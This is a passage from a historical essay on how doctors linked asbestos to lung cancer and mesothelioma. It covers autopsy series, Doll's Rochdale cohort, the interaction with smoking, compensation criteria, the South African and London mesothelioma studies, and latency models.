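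According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019), the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer, and produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile. In 1943 another German researcher, Wedler, reviewed 92 autopsies of people with asbestosis and counted 14 lung cancers. That year, the German government made lung cancer eligible for compensation if the worker also had asbestosis of any degree, though *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* (Baur, 2018) dates the decision to 1942.

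In 1939 the British Senior Medical Inspector of Factories had already reported similar figures, with 12 lung cancers among 103 people who had died with asbestosis. Nine years later, the pathologist Cureton (1948) explained in *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* that British and American researchers were still undecided. An American review of 19 cases had found no reliable answer. Ernest and N. M. Kennaway had found eight lung cancers among asbestos workers in British death certificates, but could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many people worked with asbestos.

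Cureton added a case of his own, a woman who had made asbestos pipe covers from age 15 to 22 and died of lung cancer at 37. Her aunt had worked in the same factory and died of asbestosis at 40. Supporters of the scarring theory often cited squamous metaplasia, a change in the cells lining the airways, as a step between scarring and cancer. Cureton examined many pieces of the woman's lungs and did not find it.

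Standard reference books were further behind. According to *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos* (2011), the most respected American text on industrial hygiene described asbestosis in its 1948 edition but did not mention cancer from asbestos.

### What the autopsies could show

Merewether published a larger count in 1949, and the pathologist Gloyne published another in 1951. Both compared asbestosis with silicosis. The Chief Inspector of Factories then reported on every death with asbestosis in the department's files from 1924 to 1955. Selikoff (1964) thought this count was perhaps the most striking.

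| Series | Lung cancers among people with asbestosis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Medical Inspector, 1939 | 12 of 103 (11.6%) | None |
| Wedler, 1943 | 14 of 92 (15%) | 2–6% of autopsies generally |
| Merewether, 1949 | 31 of 235 (13.2%) | 91 of 6,884 with silicosis (1.3%) |
| Gloyne, 1951 | 17 of 121 (14.1%) | 55 of 796 with silicosis (6.9%) |
| Chief Inspector, 1955 | 65 of 365 (17.8%), including cancers of the pleura | None |

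Merewether's and Gloyne's series both suggested a link between asbestosis and lung cancer, but its apparent size differed. The two series had nearly the same share of lung cancers among people with asbestosis, but their figures for silicosis differed about fivefold. Lung cancer therefore appeared ten times as common with asbestosis as with silicosis in one series, and only twice as common in the other.

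The comparison with silicosis also gave some reason to doubt the scarring theory. Silicosis scars the lungs too, so if any scarring led to cancer, the two diseases should have carried similar risks. A defender of the theory could reply that asbestosis scars the lungs in a different pattern, but the figures still suggested that asbestos had an effect that silica dust lacked or had only weakly.

Doll described another weakness of autopsy evidence in his 1975 lecture. A man who died with chest symptoms was more likely to have an autopsy if his widow could claim compensation for silicosis. Lung cancer causes chest symptoms, so the autopsy records would contain too many lung cancers. Comparing asbestosis with silicosis removes some of this bias, since widows could claim for either disease, but comparing asbestosis with autopsies in general does not.

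Every cancer in these series came with asbestosis because the researchers had selected people who had asbestosis, not because of this kind of bias. The series would have left out an insulation worker who died of lung cancer with unscarred lungs, however much asbestos he had breathed. They could show that people with asbestosis often got lung cancer, but not whether other asbestos workers did. They also could not give the risk to a living worker, because they counted deaths but not the people exposed.

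The official British counts probably overlap, since they covered deaths from the same files. If the 1955 count included all of Merewether's cases, it added 130 deaths, 34 of them (26%) with cancer. Better diagnosis and more smoking may account for part of the rise, and the later count included cancers of the pleura. Dust control that only slowed asbestosis could also have raised the proportion with cancer, because people who survive their scarring for longer have more time to develop cancer.

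### Doll's study of 113 men

In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll to examine deaths among its workers at Rochdale. Greenberg (1999), in *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers*, notes that the company's own analyses had been reassuring. Doll studied 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in places where they were liable to breathe asbestos. He included them whatever they later died of, so he had a count of the people at risk, which the autopsy series lacked.

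He used a method he had recently applied to London gas workers and later described in Doll (2001), *Cohort studies*. The researcher adds up the years the men lived at each age in each calendar period, then multiplies each total by the national death rate for men of that age in that period. The sum of these products is the number of deaths expected if the men had died at national rates.

Doll found 39 deaths where he expected 15.4, including 11 from lung cancer where he expected 0.8. If the men's risk of lung cancer had been normal, eleven or more such deaths would have occurred by chance about once in a billion times. Dividing 11 by 0.8 gives nearly 14, but the ratio is imprecise with such small numbers, and Doll put the risk at about ten times normal. The rest of the excess came from heart and lung disease in men with asbestosis.

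Microscopic examination confirmed all eleven cancers, and all eleven men had asbestosis. This is weak support for the scarring theory because nearly everyone with such long exposure had asbestosis. Merewether and Price had found it in 81% of workers with twenty years' service. If that rate applied to Doll's men and scarring had no influence on cancer, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all eleven men with cancer also had asbestosis. A post-mortem also detects milder scarring than the examinations of 1930 could, which makes the overlap even less surprising.

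Doll also found that the risk was lower in men who had worked for fewer years under the old dusty conditions. *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) reports that Doll revised his drafts to suggest that the dust rules had removed the hazard, possibly under pressure from the company, which had tried to stop the paper. The rules took effect in 1932, so a man who started work that year had worked for only twenty years by 1952. The data could show that less dust reduced the risk of cancer, but not that the rules had eliminated it.

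The paper persuaded doctors that heavily exposed asbestos workers faced a cancer risk, but it did not create much urgency. According to Greenberg, Britain took another twenty years to pass legislation aimed specifically at the lung cancer. In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society, made up mostly of industry doctors and scientists, proposed a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre, which aimed to hold the risk of asbestosis to about 1% over a working life. Tweedale notes that the society did not estimate how well the limit would protect against cancer. The scarring theory would justify this omission, though the society may simply have lacked the data.

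### How smoking complicated the picture

Doll did not ask about smoking, although he had already published three studies linking it to lung cancer. Schachtman Law's *The Last Squirmish Between Irving Selikoff and Sir Richard Doll*, a lawyer's blog post, reports that Doll later called this an oversight. The omission is unlikely to explain his result. If smokers had ten times the risk of non-smokers and seven in ten men in the general population smoked, a workforce in which everybody smoked would have about 1.4 times the national lung cancer rate, far below the tenfold rate Doll found.

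Smoking caused more trouble when researchers tried to separate the two causes. Markowitz and colleagues compared 2,377 North American insulators with 54,243 manual workers who had not worked with asbestos, and followed them from the early 1980s to 2008. Klebe and colleagues report the following risks of dying from lung cancer, relative to non-smokers without asbestos exposure:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
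|---|---|---|
| No asbestos exposure | 1 | 10.3 |
| Insulators without asbestosis on X-ray | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Insulators with asbestosis on X-ray | 7.4 | 36.8 |

If the effects of asbestos and smoking added up, smokers in the middle row would have a relative risk of 3.6 + 10.3 − 1, or 12.9. If they multiplied, it would be 3.6 × 10.3, or about 37. The observed 14.4 is close to the sum. For insulators with asbestosis, the sum is 16.7 and the product about 76, so the observed 36.8 lies between them. Other studies fit multiplication better, including an analysis of more than 17,000 lung cancer cases from Europe and Canada, in which the results for men did not depart from a multiplicative pattern.

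The combined effect of asbestos and smoking has a plausible biological explanation. Asbestos fibres help lung cells take up cancer-causing chemicals from smoke, while smoke makes the fibres harder for the airways to clear and helps them bind to the cells.

Asbestos and smoking multiply each other's effect on lung cancer risk, so the cancers can't be divided neatly between them. On the rounded figures that Gee and Greenberg cite (fivefold for asbestos, tenfold for smoking and fiftyfold for both), of every 50 lung cancers among exposed smokers, 40 would not have happened without asbestos and 45 would not have happened without smoking. These numbers add up to more than 50 because most of the cancers needed both causes. A doctor who recorded that a patient smoked had found a true cause and could easily stop looking for another. This is also masking, with tobacco rather than asbestosis as the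 known danger.

The effect of asbestos alone is easiest to see in non-smokers, but they rarely get lung cancer. A study of British asbestos workers from 1971 to 2005 included only 32 lung cancer deaths among men who had never smoked. Their estimated risk ranged from slightly below normal to nearly double. Among the North American insulators, lung cancer deaths halved within ten years of quitting smoking, despite their exposure to asbestos.

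### Lung cancer without asbestosis

Asbestosis and lung cancer both become more common with heavier asbestos exposure, so people with asbestosis would have more lung cancer even if the scarring did not cause it. To find out whether asbestos can cause lung cancer without scarring, researchers need to study people who have breathed substantial amounts of asbestos but have no scarring. Such people are hard to identify because X-rays miss mild asbestosis.

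The best-known study supporting the scarring theory followed asbestos-cement workers in Louisiana. Hughes and Weill reported in 1991 that only men whose X-rays already showed scarring had an excess of lung cancer. American doctors had examined lung tissue from 138 insulators with lung cancer and found scarring in every one. Only 113 showed it on an X-ray, so a rule requiring asbestosis on an X-ray would have excluded the other 25. As with Doll's eleven men, almost all long-serving insulators had scarred lungs, so finding scars in all 138 cannot show that the scars caused the tumours.

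Karjalainen and colleagues counted the asbestos fibres in the lungs of 113 Finnish patients with lung cancer and 297 people examined at autopsy. Those with the most fibres had 5.3 times the odds of lung cancer of those with the fewest. When the researchers excluded everyone with signs of scarring, the odds were still 2.8 times as high, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 8.7. This suggests that asbestos can raise the risk of lung cancer without asbestosis, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish it.

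Markowitz and colleagues provide firmer evidence. Non-smoking insulators without asbestosis on their first X-ray had 3.6 times the normal risk of lung cancer, with a range of 1.7 to 7.6. But 1.3% of the insulators without visible asbestosis later died of asbestosis, so some of them must have had scarring that the X-ray missed or that developed afterwards. Critics can therefore argue that hidden asbestosis explains the excess, though it would have to account for a large effect, since this group had about half the relative risk of non-smokers with visible asbestosis.

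A 2005 review of nine of the main studies found that seven supported a risk of lung cancer without asbestosis. It also found weaknesses in all nine and concluded that population studies alone probably could not settle the question. Specialists were less hesitant in a survey published in 2009, which asked researchers with at least three first-author papers on asbestos disease to rate the statement that scarring was a prerequisite for attributing lung cancer to asbestos. The median answer was 1 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement). Only 34 of the 95 experts replied, and their agreement is not independent evidence, but it shows how far opinion had moved away from requiring asbestosis.

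Klebe and colleagues conclude that lung cancer risk follows cumulative exposure and that asbestosis is mainly a sign of having breathed a lot of dust. Two of them had argued this since the 1990s, so they are not neutral, but the main findings support them. The paper describes a nearly straight-line relation between exposure and risk with no clear threshold, though some researchers think a threshold is arguable for chrysotile. If risk does rise in a straight line with exposure, the dust control of the 1930s prevented some lung cancers but could not prevent them all.

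In 2024 *The role of pathologists in the diagnosis of occupational lung diseases*, an expert opinion from the European Society of Pathology, still described the role of asbestosis as the most controversial issue about this cancer. Supporters of the scarring theory point to tumours that seem to begin within scarred tissue, and severe scarring may well add to the risk. As of 2026, the evidence favours the view that asbestos can cause lung cancer without scarring, but it is still unclear how much scarring contributes.

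### Who qualifies for compensation

Compensation rules have been slow to follow this change in opinion. In 1997 an international group of experts agreed on the Helsinki criteria, which many countries use to attribute lung cancer to asbestos in workers without asbestosis. The usual standard is a cumulative exposure of 25 f/ml-years, such as 1 f/ml for 25 years or 5 f/ml for five, which roughly doubles the risk. Among people with a doubled risk, about half the lung cancers would not have happened without asbestos, so asbestos is about as likely as not to have caused any one person's cancer.

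The figure is used to judge claims and is not a safe level of exposure. Asbestos still causes some cancers at lower exposures, but no individual can show that theirs is one of them. Critics quoted in the *Review of carcinogenicity of asbestos and proposal of approval standards* think the standard is too high. They cite a study of South Carolina textile workers that found about 2.6 times the normal risk among white men at much lower exposures.

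Germany required asbestosis for recognition of lung cancer for more than four decades after its early decision. It accepted certain pleural scarring as an alternative in 1988 and a cumulative exposure of 25 f/ml-years in 1992. The authorities still recognised only 912 of 4,368 reported cancers of the lung or larynx in 2016, compared with 1,031 of 1,304 mesotheliomas. Baur, a strong critic of the system, blames the low rate on demands for a minimum number of fibres in the lung tissue. Chrysotile, which made up about 95% of German asbestos imports, clears from the lungs fairly quickly, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that past exposure was low. But some rejected claimants may have had little exposure, and lung cancer has many other causes.

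In Britain, workers could not be considered for compensation for asbestos lung cancer until about 25 years after Doll's paper, and then only under conditions that Greenberg calls extremely limiting. The state scheme generally required asbestosis or extensive thickening of the pleura until 2006. It then began to accept lung cancer without asbestosis in people who had worked in certain jobs, usually for at least five years if any of the work took place before 1975 and at least ten years otherwise. One of the qualifying jobs is insulation work, which the Home Office had left out of the 1931 dust rules.

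## How mesothelioma was missed and then identified

Doctors had found lung cancer in asbestos workers by examining people with asbestosis, but many of the patients who revealed the cause of mesothelioma had no obvious connection with asbestos. They included housewives, cattle herders and an accountant. Before 1960 doctors repeatedly saw the tumour without recognising it. Some leading pathologists denied that it existed, and physicians often mistook its early symptoms for tuberculosis. Asbestosis contributed less to the delay, and it also provided one of the clues that helped doctors identify the tumour.

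### The dispute over whether the tumour existed

*The Epidemiology of Mesothelioma in Historical Context* (McDonald and McDonald, 1996) reports that pathologists recognised tumours of this kind before anyone mined asbestos commercially. In a history of the disease in *Malignant Mesothelioma* (Pass, Vogelzang and Carbone, 2005), Dorsett Smith dates the first pathological description of a pleural case to 1870, when the German pathologist E. L. Wagner described a growth in a 69-year-old woman as a "tubercle-like lymphadenoma". By 1946 the tumour had about thirty names, including endothelioma, pleural carcinoma and giant cell sarcoma, and anyone collecting cases from the literature had to look under all of them.

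Pathologists also disagreed about where the tumour came from. In 1924 H. E. Robertson reviewed the published cases and accepted that sarcomas (cancers of connective tissue) could start in the pleura, but held that every other pleural cancer had spread from an undetected tumour elsewhere in the body. R. A. Willis, an Australian pathologist, supported him in a textbook on tumours in 1948 and again in 1953. As late as 1957 two doctors at the London Chest Hospital reviewed 24 pleural tumours and took much the same view.

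This was a reasonable position. Cancers of other organs often spread to the pleura, and the original tumour can be small enough to miss at autopsy. Mesothelioma also varies under the microscope. Some tumours look like gland tissue, some look fibrous and many contain both. But Robertson's theory was very hard to disprove. If a pathologist searched the whole body and found no other tumour, a sceptic could always say the search had missed one.

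In 1931 Paul Klemperer and Coleman Rabin, in New York, described five cases and argued that the tumours grew from the mesothelium, the layer of cells that covers the pleura. Arthur Stout and Margaret Murray supported this in 1942 by growing tumour cells in the laboratory. The head of their department made them publish a statement of his disbelief with their paper.

The dispute mattered because doctors do not look for the cause of a disease they think does not exist. A doctor who agreed with Robertson would look for the hidden cancer in the patient's stomach or lung and have no reason to ask what had irritated the pleura.

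Few pathologists saw enough cases to form a view of their own. In Munich there were two cases in 10,829 autopsies. Seven series published between 1910 and 1938 reported 41 cases in about 46,000 autopsies, or fewer than one in a thousand. At that rate, a pathologist who performed 200 autopsies a year would see one case about every five or six years.

### Why physicians diagnosed tuberculosis

Mesothelioma of the pleura usually begins with chest pain, breathlessness and a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Tuberculosis can cause all three and was far more common, so it was the sensible first guess. Many of the patients in early reports of mesothelioma also had tuberculosis. In 1940 the American pathologist James Ewing wondered whether the long inflammation from tuberculosis had caused their tumours.

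Before effective tuberculosis drugs arrived in the late 1940s, no one would have been surprised when a patient diagnosed with the disease got steadily worse and died. Once most patients recovered with treatment, those who did not were easier to notice. Tuberculosis probably hid more mesotheliomas than asbestosis did, at least in South Africa, and better tuberculosis treatment helped to expose them.

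### Cases in asbestos workers before 1960

Several doctors nevertheless reported tumours of the pleura or abdominal lining in people who had worked with asbestos. The table follows the history by Pass and colleagues.

| Report | Tumours | What the author concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Gloyne, Britain, 1933 | One cancer of the pleura in a patient with asbestosis | No evidence that the two were related |
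| Wedler, Germany, 1943 | Two malignant growths of the pleura in 29 autopsies of asbestos workers | Cancer was too common in these workers to be chance; he did not say whether the growths were mesotheliomas |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, United States, 1947 | One mesothelioma in a patient who cut asbestos insulation board | Made no connection with asbestos |
| Cartier, Canada, 1952 | Two pleural mesotheliomas among 4,000 chrysotile miners and millers | Could not blame asbestos, because neither patient had asbestosis |
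| Weiss, Germany, 1953 | One pleural mesothelioma in a dockyard insulation worker with asbestosis | Asbestos was responsible, and the state should recognise the disease as occupational |
| Leicher, Germany, 1954 | One mesothelioma of the abdominal lining in an asbestos spinner with asbestosis | The man's work had caused it |
| Bonser and colleagues, Britain, 1955 | Four abdominal tumours consistent with mesothelioma in 72 autopsies of people with asbestosis | Made no connection with asbestos |
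| Doll, Britain, 1955 | At least one pleural tumour in a worker with asbestosis | Left it out of his analysis, which concerned lung cancer |
| Van der Schoot, Netherlands, 1958 | Two mesotheliomas in insulation workers (three by another count) | Reported the tumours together with the patients' trade |

Gloyne listed his case among complications unrelated to asbestosis, along with gallstones and a stroke. He had only one case, so he could hardly have concluded more.

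Wedler's two growths were more informative, because they amounted to 7% of his 29 autopsies, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the general series. If asbestos workers had only the ordinary risk, the chance of finding two or more such tumours in 29 autopsies would be about 1 in 3,000. The calculation is rough, because Wedler's growths may not have been mesotheliomas and people with a suspected occupational disease were more likely to have an autopsy. Even so, the comparison was possible in principle from 1943, when two New York doctors published the general figures and Wedler published his in wartime Germany.

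Most of the patients in the table had asbestosis, so doctors were finding mesothelioma through the disease they already knew. As with lung cancer, they were much more likely to miss the tumour in people who had breathed asbestos but had no lung scarring.

Cartier had two such patients but discounted them. He had identified the tumour correctly and knew where the patients worked, but he treated asbestosis as the test of whether asbestos could be to blame. His reasoning is the clearest evidence from before 1960 that asbestosis masked mesothelioma. It was understandable in 1952, because asbestosis was the accepted sign of harmful exposure and two cases among 4,000 workers might have had another cause. But he reported the cases in a discussion of someone else's paper, and never published the details that would have let others judge.

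British statistics also obscured the tumour, because the Chief Inspector of Factories counted cancers of the pleura together with lung cancers in his 1955 figures on asbestosis. Once doctors expected lung cancer in people with asbestosis, they could mistake a tumour of the pleura for another case of it.

### Kimberley and Johannesburg, 1954–1959

The discovery in South Africa began with an inquiry into asbestosis. Riva, Carnevale and colleagues (2010), in *Mesothelioma and asbestos, fifty years of evidence*, explain that the country's asbestos mines earned much less than its gold and diamond mines, and that researchers had paid more attention to silicosis. In 1954 the Government Mining Engineer asked the Pneumoconiosis Research Unit in Johannesburg, which studied lung diseases caused by dust, to find out whether South African asbestos caused the illnesses that doctors had described abroad.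 Chris Wagner, a young pathologist at the unit, worked on the question.

In February 1956 the unit examined the body of a 36-year-old labourer from the gold mines. His doctors had thought he had tuberculosis of the pleura. The previous August they had drained three litres of fluid from the right side of his chest, and later a thick jelly "which could be pulled out in threads". At the autopsy the unit found a large gelatinous tumour that filled that side and had crushed the lung. Wagner identified it as a mesothelioma and also found asbestosis in both lungs. The man came from Kuruman, in the asbestos district of the northern Cape, but nobody knew whether he had ever worked in an asbestos mine.

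Meanwhile C. A. Sleggs, who ran a tuberculosis hospital in Kimberley, was worried about a group of patients with fluid around the lung. As Doll tells it, the patients did not respond to tuberculosis drugs, and Sleggs noticed that they had all come from the same direction. The Asbestos Mountains, a range of hills with large deposits of crocidolite, lay to the west of Kimberley.

Sleggs arranged for the surgeon Paul Marchand to take samples of the pleura from living patients, and sent the samples to Wagner. The first two showed mesothelioma. Within about two years the three doctors had eight more cases from the district and five from elsewhere in South Africa, bringing the total to 16, including the gold-mine labourer. Wagner remembered the asbestos in the labourer's lungs and suggested that asbestos might explain all the cases.

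*Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) describes a group of patients that included farmers, cattle herders, a water bailiff, housewives, servants, an insurance agent and an accountant. None of them worked in the asbestos mines, which seemed to rule out asbestos exposure. The doctors therefore went back to the patients and their families and asked where the patients had lived and what they had done since childhood.

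The accountant had lived close to an asbestos mill in the district until he was seven, and had played on its waste dumps. As an adult, his only contact with asbestos was auditing a mine's books. The army discharged him in 1944 because of fluid on the left side of his chest. Doctors tested him many times for tuberculosis but never found the bacteria. He died of mesothelioma in 1957, aged about 35.

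A 42-year-old housewife who lived near Johannesburg had been treated for tuberculosis for six months. Her doctors learned only after a tissue sample showed mesothelioma that she had grown up in the asbestos district and gone to school near sheds where people broke up the ore. Her father, a farmer, had died of the same cancer in December 1957. He had mined asbestos for about twenty years, but the investigators did not get the details of his exposure until July 1959, more than two years after his diagnosis.

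Work and home were hard to separate in the district. In the early decades whole families took part in the mining. Men quarried the rock, and women and children knocked the fibre loose with small hammers. Farmers' sons took the bags of fibre to the railway by donkey wagon, a journey of up to ten days, and one patient had often slept on the bags as a boy. Between 1926 and 1931 a large mill operated within 300 yards of Kuruman's main street. Asking about a patient's present job would not have revealed any of these exposures.

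### The evidence in the 1960 paper

Wagner and colleagues described 33 patients, 22 men and 11 women, aged between 31 and 68. They judged that 32 had probably been exposed to crocidolite. Of these, 28 had links with the Cape asbestos field and four had encountered asbestos in industry elsewhere. The relatives of the remaining patient denied any exposure. By the end of June 1960 the number of cases had risen to 47, of which 45 had a possible connection to crocidolite.

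The figure of 32 out of 33 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study had no comparison group. About 81,000 people lived in the four districts with asbestos deposits in 1951. Many of them must have lived near a mine or a wagon route, so local patients with unrelated conditions, such as broken legs, would often have reported asbestos exposure too. The investigators had also begun to suspect asbestos before they took the detailed histories.

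Other parts of the evidence are stronger. Pathologists in Johannesburg had examined 10,000 lungs in five years without diagnosing a mesothelioma outside this series. Ten of the tissue samples included some lung, and eight of those showed asbestosis. The four industrial patients were especially useful because, as far as the investigators could tell, none of them had been to the asbestos district, so something else in its soil or water could not explain their tumours. Two had maintained locomotive boilers, one had lagged steam pipes and one had made fireproof clothing during the war.

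The three doctors cautiously called the paper a preliminary publication and wrote that the pathological evidence was "not conclusive", because 25 of the 33 patients had only a history of exposure and no sign of asbestos in their tissue. They also reported findings that did not fit a link with asbestos. They found no mesothelioma in the lungs of 20 asbestos miners from the Cape. In the Transvaal, where mines produced amosite and more crocidolite, the lungs of 24 people with asbestosis contained two other cancers but no mesothelioma.

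They thought too little time had passed for mesothelioma to appear in the Transvaal miners. The disease seemed to appear 20 to 40 years or more after exposure, but mining there had until recently been on a small scale, and the men examined had still been working in the mines when they died, most after fairly short service. If the three doctors had studied only these men, they would have found plenty of asbestosis and no reason to suspect mesothelioma. The historian McCulloch, whom Riva and colleagues cite, offers another explanation, that the Transvaal's mining communities were poor and isolated and had no chest specialist like Sleggs. When physicians looked seriously for mesothelioma there in the 1980s, they found it "in abundance".

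Accounts of how doctors received the paper differ. Riva and colleagues describe rapid success in the scientific community and the press. The first results had already caused a stir at a conference in Johannesburg in 1959, when a newspaper ran an interview with a delegate under the headline "Asbestos: the Killer Dust". Dorsett Smith, in Pass and colleagues, describes a muted response. Many pathologists distrusted diagnoses made from small samples of pleura, and Smith says the general view was that diagnosing a true mesothelioma required a full autopsy and signs of asbestosis. In 1968, a South African editorial still called the link with crocidolite unproven.

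If doctors had required asbestosis for a diagnosis of mesothelioma, they could never have discovered that mesothelioma occurs without it, because they would have dismissed every such case as a misdiagnosis. Requiring an autopsy was more justified, since an expert panel later confirmed only about half of the mesotheliomas recorded on Canadian death certificates between 1960 and 1968.

Wagner gave up any idea that asbestosis was necessary for mesothelioma. A few years after the 1960 paper, he wrote that the link was with exposure to asbestos, "and not necessarily with asbestosis", and mentioned a patient who had lagged boilers for just three months. But in *Asbestos carcinogenesis* (Wagner, 1975) he still presented it as accepted that lung cancers occurred in people with definite asbestosis, whereas mesothelioma could occur without any lung scarring.

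### The London Hospital cases, 1917–1964

The South African study had no comparison group, but a study in the East End of London did. In *Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos*, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) studied patients of the London Hospital, whose pathology department had kept specimens for about fifty years. The pathologist D. O'B. Hourihane re-examined the specimens and confirmed mesothelioma in 83 patients, 41 men and 42 women. The tumour was in the pleura in 56 patients and in the lining of the abdomen in 27.

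The earliest of these patients, a woman, died in 1917. Newhouse and Thompson could not trace her history, but her lung tissue showed asbestosis, so the hospital had a specimen with signs of both diseases seven years before Nellie Kershaw's inquest. Two men who had worked with asbestos in factories died in 1938 and 1941, and both had asbestosis as well as mesothelioma.

The hospital might not easily have found the link decades earlier, because only 10 of the 83 had died before 1950. Another 33 died in the 1950s and 40 between 1960 and 1964. A researcher who searched the archive in 1950 would have found about ten cases spread over more than thirty years, several of them untraceable. By the late 1950s there would have been enough cases for a study.

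Newhouse and Thompson reconstructed the patients' histories from ward notes, letters to family doctors and the staff files of a local asbestos factory, which went back to 1913. To find married women in the files, they first had to get the women's maiden names from relatives. Thompson also visited the families of 68 patients, mostly in the East End, and interviewed them for at least an hour. They obtained full histories for 76 patients and compared each with a patient of the same sex and about the same age who was in hospital in 1964 with another disease.

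| Exposure | Mesothelioma (76 patients) | Other diseases (76 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in, or delivered to, an asbestos factory | 23 | 2 |
| Worked as a lagger or insulator | 8 | 4 |
| Lived with an asbestos worker | 9 | 1 |
| Handled asbestos cargo as a docker | 0 | 2 |
| Any of these | 40 (52.6%) | 9 (11.8%) |
| None of these, but lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory | 11 of 36 (30.6%) | 5 of 67 (7.5%) |

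The odds of exposure to asbestos at work or at home were about eight times as high among the mesothelioma patients. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. Among people with neither kind of exposure, the odds of having lived near a factory were about five times as high for the patients.

The comparison had flaws. The interviewers knew which patients had mesothelioma and might have pressed their families harder. On the other hand, the comparison patients could speak for themselves, while most of the mesothelioma histories came from relatives, who forgot things or had never known them. One widow did not know that her husband had spent two months in an asbestos factory in 1941, before they married.

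The factory's files included that sort of forgotten job, and the researchers used them to identify 18 of the mesothelioma patients as exposed. If they searched the files less thoroughly for the comparison group, the difference in exposure between the groups would look too large. But 22 of the other 58 mesothelioma patients (38%) had also been exposed, still a far higher proportion than in the comparison group.

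Hourihane had decided that 17 tumours filed as mesothelioma were something else. Newhouse and Thompson traced 16 of these patients and found no exposure to asbestos, whereas half of the confirmed patients from the same years had been exposed. This makes it unlikely that they found exposure among the confirmed patients only because they would have found it in any East End family.

Nine patients had lived with someone who worked with asbestos. Most were women, typically wives who had washed their husbands' work clothes. One woman brushed the dust off her husband each night for three or four years when he came home from the docks "white with asbestos". Another patient was a boy of about nine when his older sister started work as an asbestos spinner in 1925. She died of asbestosis in 1946. A newspaper report of her inquest mentioned that she used to come home with dust on her clothes, but nobody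 then had a reason to ask whether the dust had harmed anyone else in the house. Her brother worked as a shop assistant, a sawyer of iron girders and a loader of groceries, and died of pleural mesothelioma in 1956.

Only 10 of the 31 patients exposed through their own work had held scheduled jobs. The others included eight laggers and insulators, two men who had made filters for wartime gas masks, and people who had made brake linings or mixed rubber. The number with some legal protection was probably a little higher than 10, because Newhouse and Thompson seem to have counted only jobs that required medical examinations. They left out two makers of pipe insulation, although the dust rules covered the making of insulation sections.

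Working under the rules did not guarantee safety either. Eleven of the 18 patients from the local factory had started work there before 1933, but seven started between 1933 and 1942, when the rules were in force.

Asbestosis was a poor guide to the patients exposed outside work. Lung tissue was available for only four of those who had lived with an asbestos worker or near a factory. Two had asbestos fibres in their lungs, but none had asbestosis. The sample is tiny, but the findings agree with what Wagner was finding. No medical scheme built around asbestosis would have covered these people in any case.

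Newhouse and Thompson found no asbestos exposure for 25 patients. Some of these patients had probably been exposed but had forgotten or never known it, and others may have had tumours that asbestos did not cause. The percentages also do not apply to the whole country, since the hospital was in a part of London with a large asbestos factory that used mainly crocidolite. The study established that the disease could follow exposure at work or at home, but the two researchers asked for more evidence on whether it could follow from living near a factory.

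### What doctors could have known before 1960

Some of what doctors missed was harder to see than the rest. Nobody before Wagner and his colleagues seems to have imagined that a child who played on an asbestos dump could die from the exposure thirty years later, and nothing in the earlier case reports pointed to that risk. Doll points out that before 1915 doctors had always discovered occupational cancers by noticing several patients with the same rare disease and a similar job. That method works badly for mesothelioma, whose victims have had jobs as different as accountant and cattle herder.

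Robertson's followers did not believe that primary cancer of the pleura existed, so they had no reason to ask what caused it. Many pathologists had accepted the tumour by the 1940s and could have asked about asbestos, but most did not. Stout collected 156 mesotheliomas in New York between 1919 and 1964, the largest series at any one institution, and later said that he was unaware of a single case associated with asbestosis. He may well have been right, but asbestosis is scarring of the lungs, so a patient who had breathed asbestos without scarring would not have counted. In 1958 the pathologist W. T. E. McCaughey described 11 diffuse pleural mesotheliomas in Belfast without mentioning asbestos. He made the connection a few years later, when he looked back at the cases.

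Some doctors still missed the link to asbestos after the 1960 paper. Riva and colleagues describe a 1961 report from Genoa on 24 mesotheliomas. The surgeon and pathologist who wrote it settled their doubts about whether the tumour was real, but overlooked asbestos, although the patients' occupations, recorded in the case notes, pointed to it.

Two German doctors, Weiss and Leicher, each blamed asbestos for a mesothelioma, and seven years before the South African paper of 1960, Weiss wanted the government to recognise the disease. Few people outside Germany paid attention. The historian Robert Proctor, whom Riva and colleagues quote, attributes this partly to the stigma of Nazism and partly to the caution of post-war epidemiologists, who wanted large numbers of cases. In the late 1950s some Americans in the field still argued that there were too few cases to establish a link. The South African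 paper cited none of the pre-war or wartime German work.

Heeding the German reports might have changed little in Britain. The cases were in people with heavy exposure at work, and the two that doctors firmly attributed to asbestos were in men with asbestosis. British officials could have added mesothelioma to the complications of asbestosis, as they were already doing with lung cancer, and concluded that the existing dust rules would prevent both cancers. They would have had better reason to protect laggers, but no reason to worry about laggers' wives or children who lived near a factory.

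## Why the delay between exposure and cancer kept safety claims untested

The risk of mesothelioma is close to zero for the first ten years after someone starts breathing asbestos, and most of the deaths come decades later. Even if doctors had recognised every case before 1960, they would have found few among recent recruits to the industry. A company could reduce the dust in its factory, find no cancer among its newer workers and claim the factory was safe, and nobody yet had the figures to disprove it.

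### How the risk grows with time

Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, analysed 236 mesotheliomas among 17,800 North American insulation workers. The death rate rose with about the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure, so doubling the time multiplied the rate by about 8 to 16. Age at first exposure made little or no difference, so men who started at 20 and men who started at 40 had similar rates thirty years later. Four smaller groups, including textile workers at Rochdale, fitted the same curve.

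The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a version of this model in 1986 that also allows for the amount of dust and the length of exposure. In the notation used here, the formula that EPA (2008) sets out in a draft review is:

I = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

- **I** is the rate of mesothelioma, in deaths per person per year.
- **K** is the potency of the asbestos, a constant that researchers estimate from groups of exposed workers.
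- **f** is the concentration of asbestos in the air, in fibres per millilitre.
- **d** is the number of years of exposure.
- **t** is the number of years since exposure began.

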